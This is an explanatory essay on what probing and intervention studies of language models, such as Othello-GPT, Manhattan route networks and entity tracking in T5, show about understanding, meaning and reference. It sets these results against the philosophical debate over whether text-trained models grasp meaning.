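# What world-model findings show about understanding, meaning and reference in language models

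## Three claims about language models that are often confused

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers have found internal states in language models that match what a text is about, such as the position on a game board, the contents of a short story or the location of a city. These results bear on an older dispute in philosophy and linguistics over whether a machine that has learned about the world only through text can understand language, and whether the words it produces mean or refer to anything.

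As a model processes an input, it computes numbers called activations. The world state of a text is the state of the situation, game or place the text is about, such as which squares of a board hold a disc. Researchers usually look for a world state by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from the activations. They may also carry out an intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as it would if the represented fact had changed. A world-state finding is a positive result from either method.

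When Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing in 2022, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field. The disagreement is partly about the models and partly due to the phrase "understand language", which covers several claims that a person can accept or reject separately.

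### Next-token training

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how the training works. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position in the text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens before it:

P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_{i−1})

After "To be or not to", a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. During training, a loss function scores each prediction. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the token that came next. If that token is "be", a network that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, to lower the loss. It repeats this step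 over a corpus that may run to trillions of words. To generate text, the trained network predicts a token, appends it to the input and predicts again.

At this stage the model receives only text, with no photographs or sensor readings to connect to the sentences. To make chat products, developers train the model further on example conversations and on responses ranked by human raters, and many current systems also take images. A claim about models trained only on text may therefore need restating before it applies to a commercial chatbot.

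The training task doesn't establish that a model can only predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does. A network might lower its loss by storing common word sequences, by computing something about the situation the words describe, or both. Computing something about the situation can help because the situation often determines which words come next. Researchers have to examine the trained network to learn how much it does of each, and world-state findings come from such examinations.

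### Form, meaning and the octopus

The best-known argument that text cannot supply meaning comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (short for natural language understanding). They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, and it concerns something outside language, such as getting a listener to open a window. They define meaning as the relation that pairs expressions with the communicative intents they can evoke, written M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents.

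Bender and Koller also recognise standing meaning, the conventional part of meaning that stays constant from one occasion to the next. A speaker chooses an expression whose standing meaning suits their intent. The listener works out the intent from that standing meaning, the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much form it receives.

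Bender and Koller illustrate their thesis with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O starts with no English and cannot see either island, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict how B will answer A. O then cuts the cable and begins to answer A in B's place. It handles small talk well because it has encountered many similar exchanges. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends the instructions and asks what B thinks of it. O has never seen a coconut or a rope and can only return the kind of encouragement B used to send. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, and O has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller conclude that O learned the form of English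 without its meaning, and that A had supplied the meaning of O's earlier replies herself.

Bender and Koller's second example is a model trained on a huge collection of Java programs, with no record of what any program does when it runs, and then asked to execute one. They agree that the test is unfair, and they use the unfairness to show which information the training data lack. They also concede that real collections of code contain unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to interpret those tests would have partial access to something beyond form.

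Models have improved a great deal since 2020, and Millière and Buckner note that they now converse fluently on virtually any topic. A chatbot would very likely send A some workable advice about the sticks, but how much this damages the argument is disputed. Bender and Koller considered a parallel case, in which models trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translations between them, learn to translate as accurately as models trained on translated pairs. They allowed that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but said one could instead infer that accurate translation does not require understanding.

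### What the three claims are

The octopus cannot work out what is happening on A's island when the bear arrives, could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, and has no access to what A wants. Bender and Koller treat all three deficits as a lack of meaning. An experiment on a language model may bear on one of them but not the others, so it helps to separate three claims.

The claim of situation understanding is that the model grasps the state of affairs a text describes. Someone who reads "I took the key out of the drawer and left it under the mat" knows the key is under the mat. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tests for this with passages in which a character moves an object. A model that coherently represents the people and events should give the new location a higher probability than the old one.

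The claim of public-language meaning is that a model's sentences have their ordinary meaning in the shared language, whoever produces them. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, ask whether "Madrid is the capital of Spain", as output by Claude, has its ordinary meaning and so expresses a truth. They set aside the harder question of whether Claude itself means anything by it. That question is about speaker's meaning, which is what a speaker intends to communicate with the words. The two kinds of meaning can also differ when people use language. If a host types "Tuesday" on an invitation but has Thursday in mind, the invitation is still for Tuesday.

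The claim of reference is that a model's words are about actual things. Stone and Stojnić cite the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 for a children's camp on two odd days and received almost a dozen names. He found that every one belonged to a real camp, and he enrolled his children in one. He took the names to refer to those camps. People who complain that a chatbot invented a source make a similar assumption, since the complaint implies that a better answer would have referred to a real one.

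Ordinary cases show that one of these claims can be true when another is false. Readers of a novel can keep track of who is in the house, although the characters do not exist and their names refer to nobody. Someone who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano can read a false sentence about him and repeat it. What she says is false of Peano, so her word refers to him, as Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* A clerk who copies out a sentence in a language she cannot read produces a meaningful sentence without understanding it. A spectator can follow a game of chess without using words.

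Theorists disagree about how these claims relate in general. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a name's sense from its reference and held that a name can have a sense without a reference, as "Odysseus" may. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes the later debate, in which Gareth Evans rejected sense without reference. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that meaning requires reference and say that nearly everyone agrees. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) locate meaning largely in the relations between concepts, and they point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful though it refers to nothing. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that meaning requires reference, evidence against reference is also evidence against meaning. Anyone whose argument depends on this link has to state and defend it.

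### How enthusiasts and critics run them together

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and educator, gives a clear example of how enthusiasts infer understanding from world models. In *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), he grants that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding. He then cites Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, whose activations turned out to match the position on the board. Ng has little doubt that models trained on human text also build world models, and he concludes that "to some extent, they do understand the world".

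Ng's argument combines three claims. The first, that a small network encodes a board, is a finding. The second, that large models trained on ordinary text contain comparable states, is an extrapolation that further experiments can check. The third, that such states amount to understanding, requires a theory of understanding, which Ng does not offer. The argument also changes the meaning of "the world" from a board of sixty-four squares to the place where people live. Ng separately cites evidence that models tuned to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages, but this evidence concerns behaviour and is independent of the board finding.

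Kenneth Li, who led the Othello experiment, is more cautious in his essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* He imagines a crow outside a window that hears two friends call out their Othello moves and begins to call out legal moves of its own. The friends find seeds on the windowsill laid out like the board, and when one of them rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position. Li concludes that the crow relies on more than surface statistics, but he declines to comment on whether it "understands" what it hears. The Othello finding gives even less support to claims about grounding, meaning whatever makes an internal state about an actual thing without an interpreter's help. A computer program could generate all the training games, in which case the board that the probe recovers would not correspond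 to any actual board.

Critics conflate the claims in the opposite direction, starting from the model's lack of contact with objects. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), though, set out every step in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that models train on text alone, so they have no information about the things words refer to and cannot form the intention to refer to them. Expressions have literal meaning only if they are backed by suitable intentions, so the outputs are meaningless. A world-state finding bears only on the premise about information. Someone who used it to refute that premise would still have to show that models form intentions, or that meaning does not require the model to have them. Stone and Stojnić argue the latter. They call meaning "a low bar", which a sentence can clear even though the system that produced it has no mind.

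Public debate tends to skip the steps between saying that a model has no contact with objects and concluding that it doesn't comprehend. In *The Pope appears to understand AI better than Geoffrey Hinton does*, Gary Marcus approvingly quotes Pope Leo XIV: "True comprehension comes from experience, not text approximation." Yet people comprehend a good deal about places and events that they know only from reading. A defender of the remark would answer that human readers draw on other experience, whereas a text-trained model has none. This serious reply depends on a claim about what comprehension requires, and a model's lack of contact with objects doesn't establish that claim.

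Bender and Koller's conclusion depends partly on their definition of meaning as a link between form and something outside language. A theorist who locates meaning in the relations between concepts can accept their premises about training data and still reject their conclusion. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that their own question is whether a model's words refer, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and what they mean. Someone who has read only one false sentence about Peano has learned almost nothing about him, but when she uses his name, it still refers to him.

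### The necessity and sufficiency questions

Researchers can avoid confusing these claims by stating the one they mean to test before looking at the evidence, precisely enough that someone could deny it while accepting the other two, and then naming the theory that links it to internal states. Millière and Buckner observe that background assumptions about meaning, reference and representation determine which evidence counts as relevant, and that this explains how knowledgeable researchers reach opposite conclusions about the same system. If a word's reference depends on the history of its use, as externalists about reference hold, a speaker's internal states matter fairly little to it. Internal states matter a great deal if meaning lies in conceptual role, which is the pattern of inferences and relations among those states.

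Two questions then remain. The necessity question is whether the claim would still be true if the model had no world state. If it would, the claim does not need the finding, and a model without a world state would not be a counterexample. A failed search does not prove that the state is absent, because the probe may have been too crude. The sufficiency question is whether the claim could be false even if the finding held exactly as reported. If it could, the finding is not enough to establish the claim.

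A finding that is neither necessary nor sufficient may still be good evidence. Evidence supports a claim when it is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if the claim is false, and the standard rule for revising odds gives the size of the effect:

odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding if the claim is true) / P(finding if the claim is false)

If the two probabilities are equal, the finding doesn't change the odds, however striking it is. The probabilities depend on the theory, so we need the theory before we can assess the finding. Later evidence can also defeat this kind of support. Millière and Buckner describe a model's performance on a task as "defeasible evidence" of competence, because a model that solves a benchmark may fail after a trivial change to the questions.

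The procedure is easiest to see in an example without computers. A hotelkeeper finds a street map in the coat pocket of a traveller who has just arrived in town, and wonders whether she can find her way around. Made precise, the claim is that she can get from one place in the town to another without asking for help. A plausible theory is that this ability depends on usable information about the streets, in her memory or on paper. The claim could be true even if she had no map, since she may have grown up there. It could also be false with the map in her pocket, if she is carrying it for a friend or has never learned to read one.

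Carrying a map is still evidence that a newcomer can find their way. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of newcomers who can find their way carry a map, compared with 20 per cent of those who cannot. Finding a map on a newcomer then triples the odds that they can find their way. If one newcomer in five can, the probability rises from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. Among everyone in the street, carrying a map would be evidence against being able to find the way, because residents know the town best and seldom carry maps of it.

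Suppose a hotelkeeper erases a bridge from a traveller's map, and she then takes the long way round. He has good reason to think that the map guides her. Similarly, an intervention can show that a language model uses a state that a probe has recovered. Other claims about the map need other evidence. The small cross on it means "church" by mapmakers' convention, even if the person carrying the map can't read it. On one theory, whether it is a map of this town depends on where the surveyor worked. The bridge experiment can't settle that, because the traveller would take the same detour if the map came from a fantasy novel whose invented town had the same street plan.

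## Reading a world-state experiment: what was found and how firmly

World-state findings vary in strength. When researchers report that a network contains a game board, they may mean only that a probe can predict the board from its activations, or they may mean something much stronger. Four grades of result are worth keeping apart:

- Readable: a probe recovers the state from the activations.
- Used: when an experimenter changes the state, the output changes to match.
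- Accurate across the domain: the state is correct in rare cases as well as common ones.
- Updated by the right rules: when something happens in the game or situation, the state changes as the rules of that game or situation require.

A state can be readable without affecting what the network does. It can also guide the output in familiar positions but go wrong in unfamiliar ones. Researchers have examined Othello-GPT for all four, and they can check each answer against a short program that implements the rules.

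### The game, the data and the legal moves

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a move can alter squares some distance away. The list of moves gives only the square where each disc was placed, so the entry "D3" does not show which colour the disc on D3 is twenty moves later.

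Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on such lists. Toshniwal and colleagues had trained a model on chess transcripts in 2021 and found that it predicted legal moves, but they did not look for a board inside it. Li's network has eight layers and represents each position in a list by 512 numbers at every layer. Its vocabulary is sixty tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. The weights start out random, so the network begins with no information that B4 and C4 are neighbours.

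Li and colleagues trained one version of the model on about 110,000 championship games, in which people were trying to win, and another on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program chose legal moves at random. They then checked, at every step of games neither version had seen, whether the move with the highest probability was legal. That move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy with random weights.

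To test whether the network had memorised its games, the researchers trained another copy on synthetic data without the games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The new copy still erred only 0.02 per cent of the time, so it cannot have been recalling whole games. It might still have learned many partial regularities, such as the fact that no square appears twice in a list of moves, so legal play alone cannot show whether it tracks a board.

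### Recovering the board with a probe

To look for a representation of the board, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe takes the 512 activations at one layer and gives the probabilities that its square is black, white or empty.

linear probe: p(x) = softmax(W x)

non-linear probe: p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

Each W is a table of weights that the probe learns. Softmax turns three scores into probabilities, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The linear probe can only add up the activations in fixed proportions, while the non-linear one has an intermediate step that lets it combine them in more complicated ways. The researchers trained the probes on activations paired with the true board, which a program works out by playing through the moves. They held back a fifth of the pairs to measure errors.

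The best non-linear probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised network, and it got 26.2 per cent wrong at the same layer. This is a stricter baseline than always answering "empty", which is wrong about 47 per cent of the time, because random weights still preserve some information about which moves occurred and the probe can use it. The drop from 26.2 to 1.7 per cent is therefore evidence that training produced a representation of the board, but getting three squares in four right would not be.

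*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) points out that a powerful enough probe may compute a feature instead of extracting it. The random-network control shows that the probe cannot compute the board from just any activations, but a trained network might still hold the moves in a form that makes the board easier for the probe to compute. A linear probe has much less scope for this, and Li's linear probes did badly, with an error that never fell below 20 per cent, against about 27 per cent for the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board in an essentially non-linear form. A more general objection is that the probe has recovered only a consequence of the input, since the moves and the fixed rules together determine a unique board, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning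 Systems* (2026) explains.

### Why "mine" and "yours" worked

Nanda and colleagues used the network that Li had trained on synthetic games and changed only the probe labels. Their linear probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent with black and white labels to 99.6 per cent.

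A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For a square with a disc on it, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Writing black as +1 and white as −1, the colour of the disc is

colour = m × t

Suppose the network stores m along one direction in its activations. A high value along that direction then means a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns. A linear probe applies the same weights on every turn, so it cannot reverse its answer when the turn changes. A non-linear probe can, which is why Li's non-linear probes succeeded on black and white. The linear probe's 75 per cent accuracy also fits. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, and a linear probe can identify those from the moves played. If it guessed the colour of the rest, it would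 be right about 76 per cent of the time (53 + 47/2).

The network's parts seem to follow the same coding. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads, the components that carry information from one point in the list to another, that draw only on the current player's moves, and others that draw only on the opponent's. Coding squares as "mine" and "yours" also suits the game, because a single rule for legal moves then works for both players. Li's linear probes had failed because the researchers assumed that the network coded squares by colour, as a human spectator would. Someone who stopped there could have reported the probe's error correctly and still wrongly concluded that the board was not linearly readable.

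Later work has confirmed and extended the result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) probes several other language models, and MetaOthello, a 2026 study, looks at networks that learn more than one set of rules. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, again reached 99 per cent accuracy with linear probes on Othello-GPT. They then matched that accuracy with a probe that has one set of numbers for the squares, another for the three possible contents, and a rule for combining them. This probe has 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. The network therefore seems to represent squares and their contents separately, and so small a probe is unlikely to be working out the board itself instead of reading it from the network.

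### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues chose a position B and a target position B′ that differs from it in one square. They changed the activations until the probe reported B′, by repeatedly applying this step:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

L measures the mismatch between the probe's reading and B′, the derivative gives the direction in which the mismatch grows fastest, and α sets the step size. The edit changes the activations while the probe's weights stay fixed. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also use activations that still encode the old board, and they partly undid the change. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards.

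Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves. They counted one error for each illegal move in the network's list and one for each legal move missing from it. Measured against that board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 after it. Because the two lists have the same length, every wrong move counts twice, so an average of 0.12 errors means about six wrong moves per hundred cases.

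The experiment covered a thousand such cases on boards that legal play can reach and a thousand on boards that it cannot, such as those with two separate islands of discs. On the unreachable boards, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is the more telling one because no sequence of legal moves leads to these boards. The network therefore cannot have memorised what usually follows them, and its predictions had to come from the edited state. The edit also cannot simply have scrambled the network, because the score counts every missing legal move as an error.

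Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a simpler method. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations and averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc already played, with 0.02 errors. Lee and colleagues edited several squares at once, and the errors stayed near zero. Othello-GPT therefore uses its board representation, which can also be read from its activations, at least in the synthetic version.

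A network can use a board representation without always relying on it. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer from which the network's top moves were all legal. If the network always worked out the board before choosing its moves, the correct board would appear at the earlier layer. From about move 30 onwards, however, the legal moves often appeared before the full board, and more often as the game went on. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so a cruder calculation may be enough to find legal moves. The probes also became less accurate towards the end, but editing the board in those late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors against 1.988. The researchers suggest that the network has several circuits for the same job, one of which uses the board representation.

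### Is the board right everywhere?

The headline probe figure and the legal-move figure are both averages over positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* how badly the legal-move figure can mislead. They consider a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and a thousand rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full and a move is legal if its column has room. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven has no information about the board, yet it picks a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

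Looking one move ahead therefore cannot separate positions that differ only in what becomes possible later. Vafa and colleagues proposed two further tests. The compression test takes two different histories that lead to the same position and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A model "allows" a move if it assigns that move a probability above 0.01. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different positions and checks whether the model reproduces the differences in their legal continuations. Recall is the share of true differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

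They applied the tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan. They represented the borough as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets and computed routes between the start and end points of taxi rides, written as lists of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random walks. All three did very well on the older measures. Almost every turn they predicted was possible, and a linear probe identified the current intersection correctly in at least 91 per cent of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path 97 per cent of the time.

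The table gives the scores on the new tests for these networks and the two versions of Othello-GPT. The last column gives the share of routes or games that remained valid when each step had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a randomly chosen legal step.

| Network and training data | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
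| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Manhattan, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A model fails the compression test on a pair of histories if it allows even one move after one history but not the other, anywhere in thirty sampled continuations, so a score of 0.10 does not mean that nine tenths of the map is wrong. The detours are independent evidence that something is wrong. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99 per cent of its trips without detours, but only 69 per cent when each step had a 1 per cent chance of a detour. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It included streets running in impossible directions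 and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. When they introduced random errors into routes from the true map at the same rate as the network's errors, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan.

The standard synthetic Othello-GPT passes the tests in this work, although critics sometimes cite the work as a refutation of the Othello finding. The championship version fails, and there were earlier signs of this in Li's results, where its best non-linear probe had an error of 9.4 per cent, compared with 1.7 for the synthetic version. Its low recall may come partly from its training rather than from a faulty board, because a network that imitates experts will give legal but foolish moves a low probability. Training explains its compression score less well, since the same position reached by two routes should mostly call for the same good moves.

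Vafa and colleagues report that networks trained on random data had better world models than networks trained on purposeful data, both in Othello and in Manhattan navigation. But the random-data networks also had far more data, so randomness may not be the only cause. The synthetic Othello network was trained on well over a hundred times as many games as the championship one, and the Manhattan random-walk network on about thirty times as many routes as the shortest-path one. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from networks trained on an enormous and unusually varied set of cases. People write ordinary text for a purpose, as experts play championship games, so the synthetic result may overstate how good a world model to expect from a network trained on ordinary text.

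### Does it follow the right rules?

A model's board can be correct in every position anyone has checked and still come from a process unlike the rules of Othello. A person following a game updates a mental board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot do this, because it has eight layers and a game can have sixty moves. Instead, it rebuilds the board from the whole list of moves each time. It also encodes which discs have just changed colour, and editing that feature changes its predictions. "Updated by the right rules" can therefore mean only that the model produces successive boards related as the rules require, and will continue to do so in new cases.

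In 2024 Lin and colleagues described individual neurons in Othello-GPT that behave like narrow rules for working out the state of the board. One responds when A4 has just been played and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rules of Othello can be stated without naming particular squares, but the network seems to hold many special cases, each covering a short stretch of one line.

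Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched systematically for such neurons by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict when each neuron is active. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. To test whether the network uses these rules, they took a square that can be legal through two different patterns, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons associated with one pattern. For the 48 squares outside the central sixteen, the move's probability fell to under 1 per cent of its previous value in 7.7 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern did. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees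 describe. But 7.7 per cent is low, which suggests, as Singh and colleagues accept, that the network has other ways of reaching the same prediction.

These local rules are consistent with the network representing the board, since their inputs are the contents of squares. In Singh and colleagues' account, the early layers construct the board, and layers 5 and 6 apply the rules to it. The rules do cast doubt on how general the process is. A long enough list of special cases gives the same answers as the general rule except where the list has gaps. Whether such a network "has learned the rules of Othello" depends on whether the phrase means giving the right answers or having a compact procedure that guarantees them.

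Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sorted illegal moves into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any enemy disc, and playing out of turn. Across a thousand games, the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves stays below about 7 per cent for most of the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. At that point, about one in fourteen moves sampled from the network's output would break the rules. Li's figure of 0.01 per cent is compatible with this because it measures how often the single most probable move was illegal.

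They also found that linear probes separate legal from illegal moves, and the three kinds of violation from one another. A second detector, which needs no labelled examples, measures how far the activations shift from each move to the next, compared with the usual shift in legal games. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it ranks the illegal move higher about 68 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50. Applying it to a re-expressed version of the activations raised this to about 75 per cent. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests for later work, so their result shows that rule violations can be read from the activations, but not whether the network uses that information.

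### Four kinds of world

Most of this precision is possible because Othello is a closed game. Its complete state is whose turn it is and whether each square is black, white or empty. Kenneth Li, in his essay for The Gradient, calls this state a "sufficient statistic", meaning that once we know it, we don't need the earlier moves to work out which moves are legal next. Training on random legal games therefore rewards a network very directly for tracking the board. Li observes that for large language models, researchers know at best a small part of the corresponding world model. The next word in a novel depends on the narrator's style and the genre as well as on the situation, so training rewards tracking the situation less directly.

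A described situation is a different kind of world because the text settles some facts and leaves most of them open. A story may say that there is a key under a mat without giving the colour of the mat, the weather or the name of the street. No one can list the full state and score a probe against it, but researchers can test a few facts that the text does settle. Vafa and colleagues did this with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the seating, but scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of statements and rejected it after an equivalent set. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the score is weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful for detecting an inconsistent state behind correct answers without examining the model's internals. It is also more relevant to situation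 understanding than any board game, because the input is ordinary language about people and things.

A running program's state is the set of values its variables hold at a given step. The program's text doesn't list these values, but the definition of the programming language fixes them exactly, and anyone can run the program to check them. With this in mind, Jin and Rinard studied a model trained on programs. Programs appeal to people interested in meaning because what an instruction does when it runs is a natural candidate for its meaning. In Othello, the notation "D3" has a conventional use, but the transcripts contain no statements that could be true or false of anything outside the game.

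Real places differ from all of these because the facts about them do not depend on the text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for the locations of real cities in a language model's activations, and could score their probes against an atlas. This is the only case in which a model can match everything it has read and still be wrong. Vafa's Manhattan is a mixed case, since the streets are real but a program generated every route from a finished map, and the training data contained no errors about the city. Ordinary text contains many errors. If a novel puts a cathedral in a town that has none, a model that represents the town as the novel describes it will be wrong about the real town. An experimenter who probes for the cathedral has to decide beforehand whether to score the result against the novel or the town.

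## Checking whether a model keeps track of a described situation

Suppose a language model is given a two-sentence story: "A chemist filled a beaker with red liquid. Then she drained it and put it back on the shelf." A reader who follows the story knows that the beaker ends up empty, although the word "empty" does not appear. To test whether language models keep track of such facts, researchers have probed and edited the models' activations and asked the models questions.

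### The items a text introduces

In 1976 the linguist Lauri Karttunen used the term "discourse referent" for an item that a text introduces and that later words can refer back to. In this story, the phrase "a beaker" introduces the beaker, and "it" in the second sentence refers back to the beaker. If the story had begun "The chemist had no beaker", then "she drained it" would make no sense, because "it" would have nothing to refer to.

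*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) uses a recipe as an example. The cook puts ingredients in "a bowl", mixes them into "a light batter" and makes sure "the final batter" has no lumps. The bowl and the light batter are new items, while the final batter is the same item as the light batter. The lumps are not items, because the cook is supposed to prevent them.

In the early 1980s Irene Heim and Hans Kamp turned Karttunen's observation into formal theories. In Heim's version, a listener keeps a file with one card for each item. "A beaker" opens a new card, and "it" sends the listener back to an existing one. For the chemist story, the file develops like this:

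| Card | After the first sentence | After the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a chemist, who filled 2 with 3 | the same chemist, who has drained 2 |
| 2 | a beaker, which holds 3 | the same beaker, empty, on 4 |
| 3 | red liquid, in 2 | the same liquid, no longer in 2 |
| 4 | | a shelf, which holds 2 |

Kamp's theory uses a list of items and conditions instead of cards, and it also specifies when a text is true. The story is true if we can match every item with an actual individual so that all the conditions hold. A reader can therefore keep the file without a mistake even if this matching is impossible because nobody ever filled such a beaker.

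*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) uses a related idea called an information state, which is the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. For example, whether a chest holds a key, whether it holds an apple, and whether someone has eaten the apple are three facts with eight possible combinations if treated as independent. The sentence "The only thing in the chest is an old key" makes the first fact true and the second false but leaves the third open, so two combinations remain. A probe for information states therefore has to classify each fact as true, false or unknown.

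### Beakers and text adventures

Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas worked with two pretrained language models, BART (139 million weights) and T5 (220 million weights), both small by current standards. (Kenneth Li, of the Othello experiment, is a different researcher.) In each model, an encoder processes the whole input and produces activations for every token, and a decoder uses those activations to write a continuation. The researchers trained the models further on two tasks and then froze the encoders.

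In the first task, called Alchemy, each text starts by listing the contents of seven beakers, as in "the first beaker has 2 green". It then gives instructions for draining, pouring and mixing, which people wrote for an earlier dataset. The model learns to predict the next instruction. The text never lists the contents again, but a program can work them out after every step.

The second task uses TextWorld, a generator of text-adventure games in which a player types commands and the game describes the results. The player may not have explored every room, so some facts remain unknown, such as whether an old key fits a door. The researchers decided which facts to label as unknown by training another BART model and using its confidence, so these labels are less reliable than the beaker labels.

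The beaker probe compares two sets of numbers. One comes from running a candidate description, such as "the second beaker has 3 red", through the encoder. The other, x_b, is the average of the activations on the words that first described beaker b. The probe chooses the volume v and colour c that maximise

embed("the b beaker has v c") · (W x_b + β)

where W and β are the numbers that the probe learns. It thus looks for the final contents in the words that gave the initial ones. This can work because the encoder processes the later instructions too, so the activations on "the first beaker has 2 green" can reflect what happens to that beaker afterwards.

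The table gives T5's results as percentages. An "item" is one beaker in Alchemy, and one object or pair of objects in TextWorld. The probe scores on an item only if it gets every fact about that item right.

| What the prediction uses | Alchemy, single items | Alchemy, whole situation | TextWorld, single items | TextWorld, whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and trained on the task | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
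| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Network trained on the task only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Always giving the commonest final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The probe beats every baseline, and most of its advantage comes from pretraining on ordinary text. On single beakers, T5 does almost as well without training on the beaker task as with it, while a network trained only on the task does no better than assuming nothing has changed. The whole-situation score for Alchemy is low partly because all seven beakers must be right. If the probe's errors were independent, 75.5 per cent accuracy on each beaker would give about 14 per cent for all seven (0.755⁷), close to the observed figure.

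Li, Nye and Andreas also tested where the information is encoded. In Alchemy, a probe did best on the words describing the beaker in question, especially the colour word. When applied to words describing a different beaker, it barely improved on the 32.4 per cent baseline. In TextWorld, which words were probed mattered much less, and probing mentions of a different object lowered the score by only one to three percentage points.

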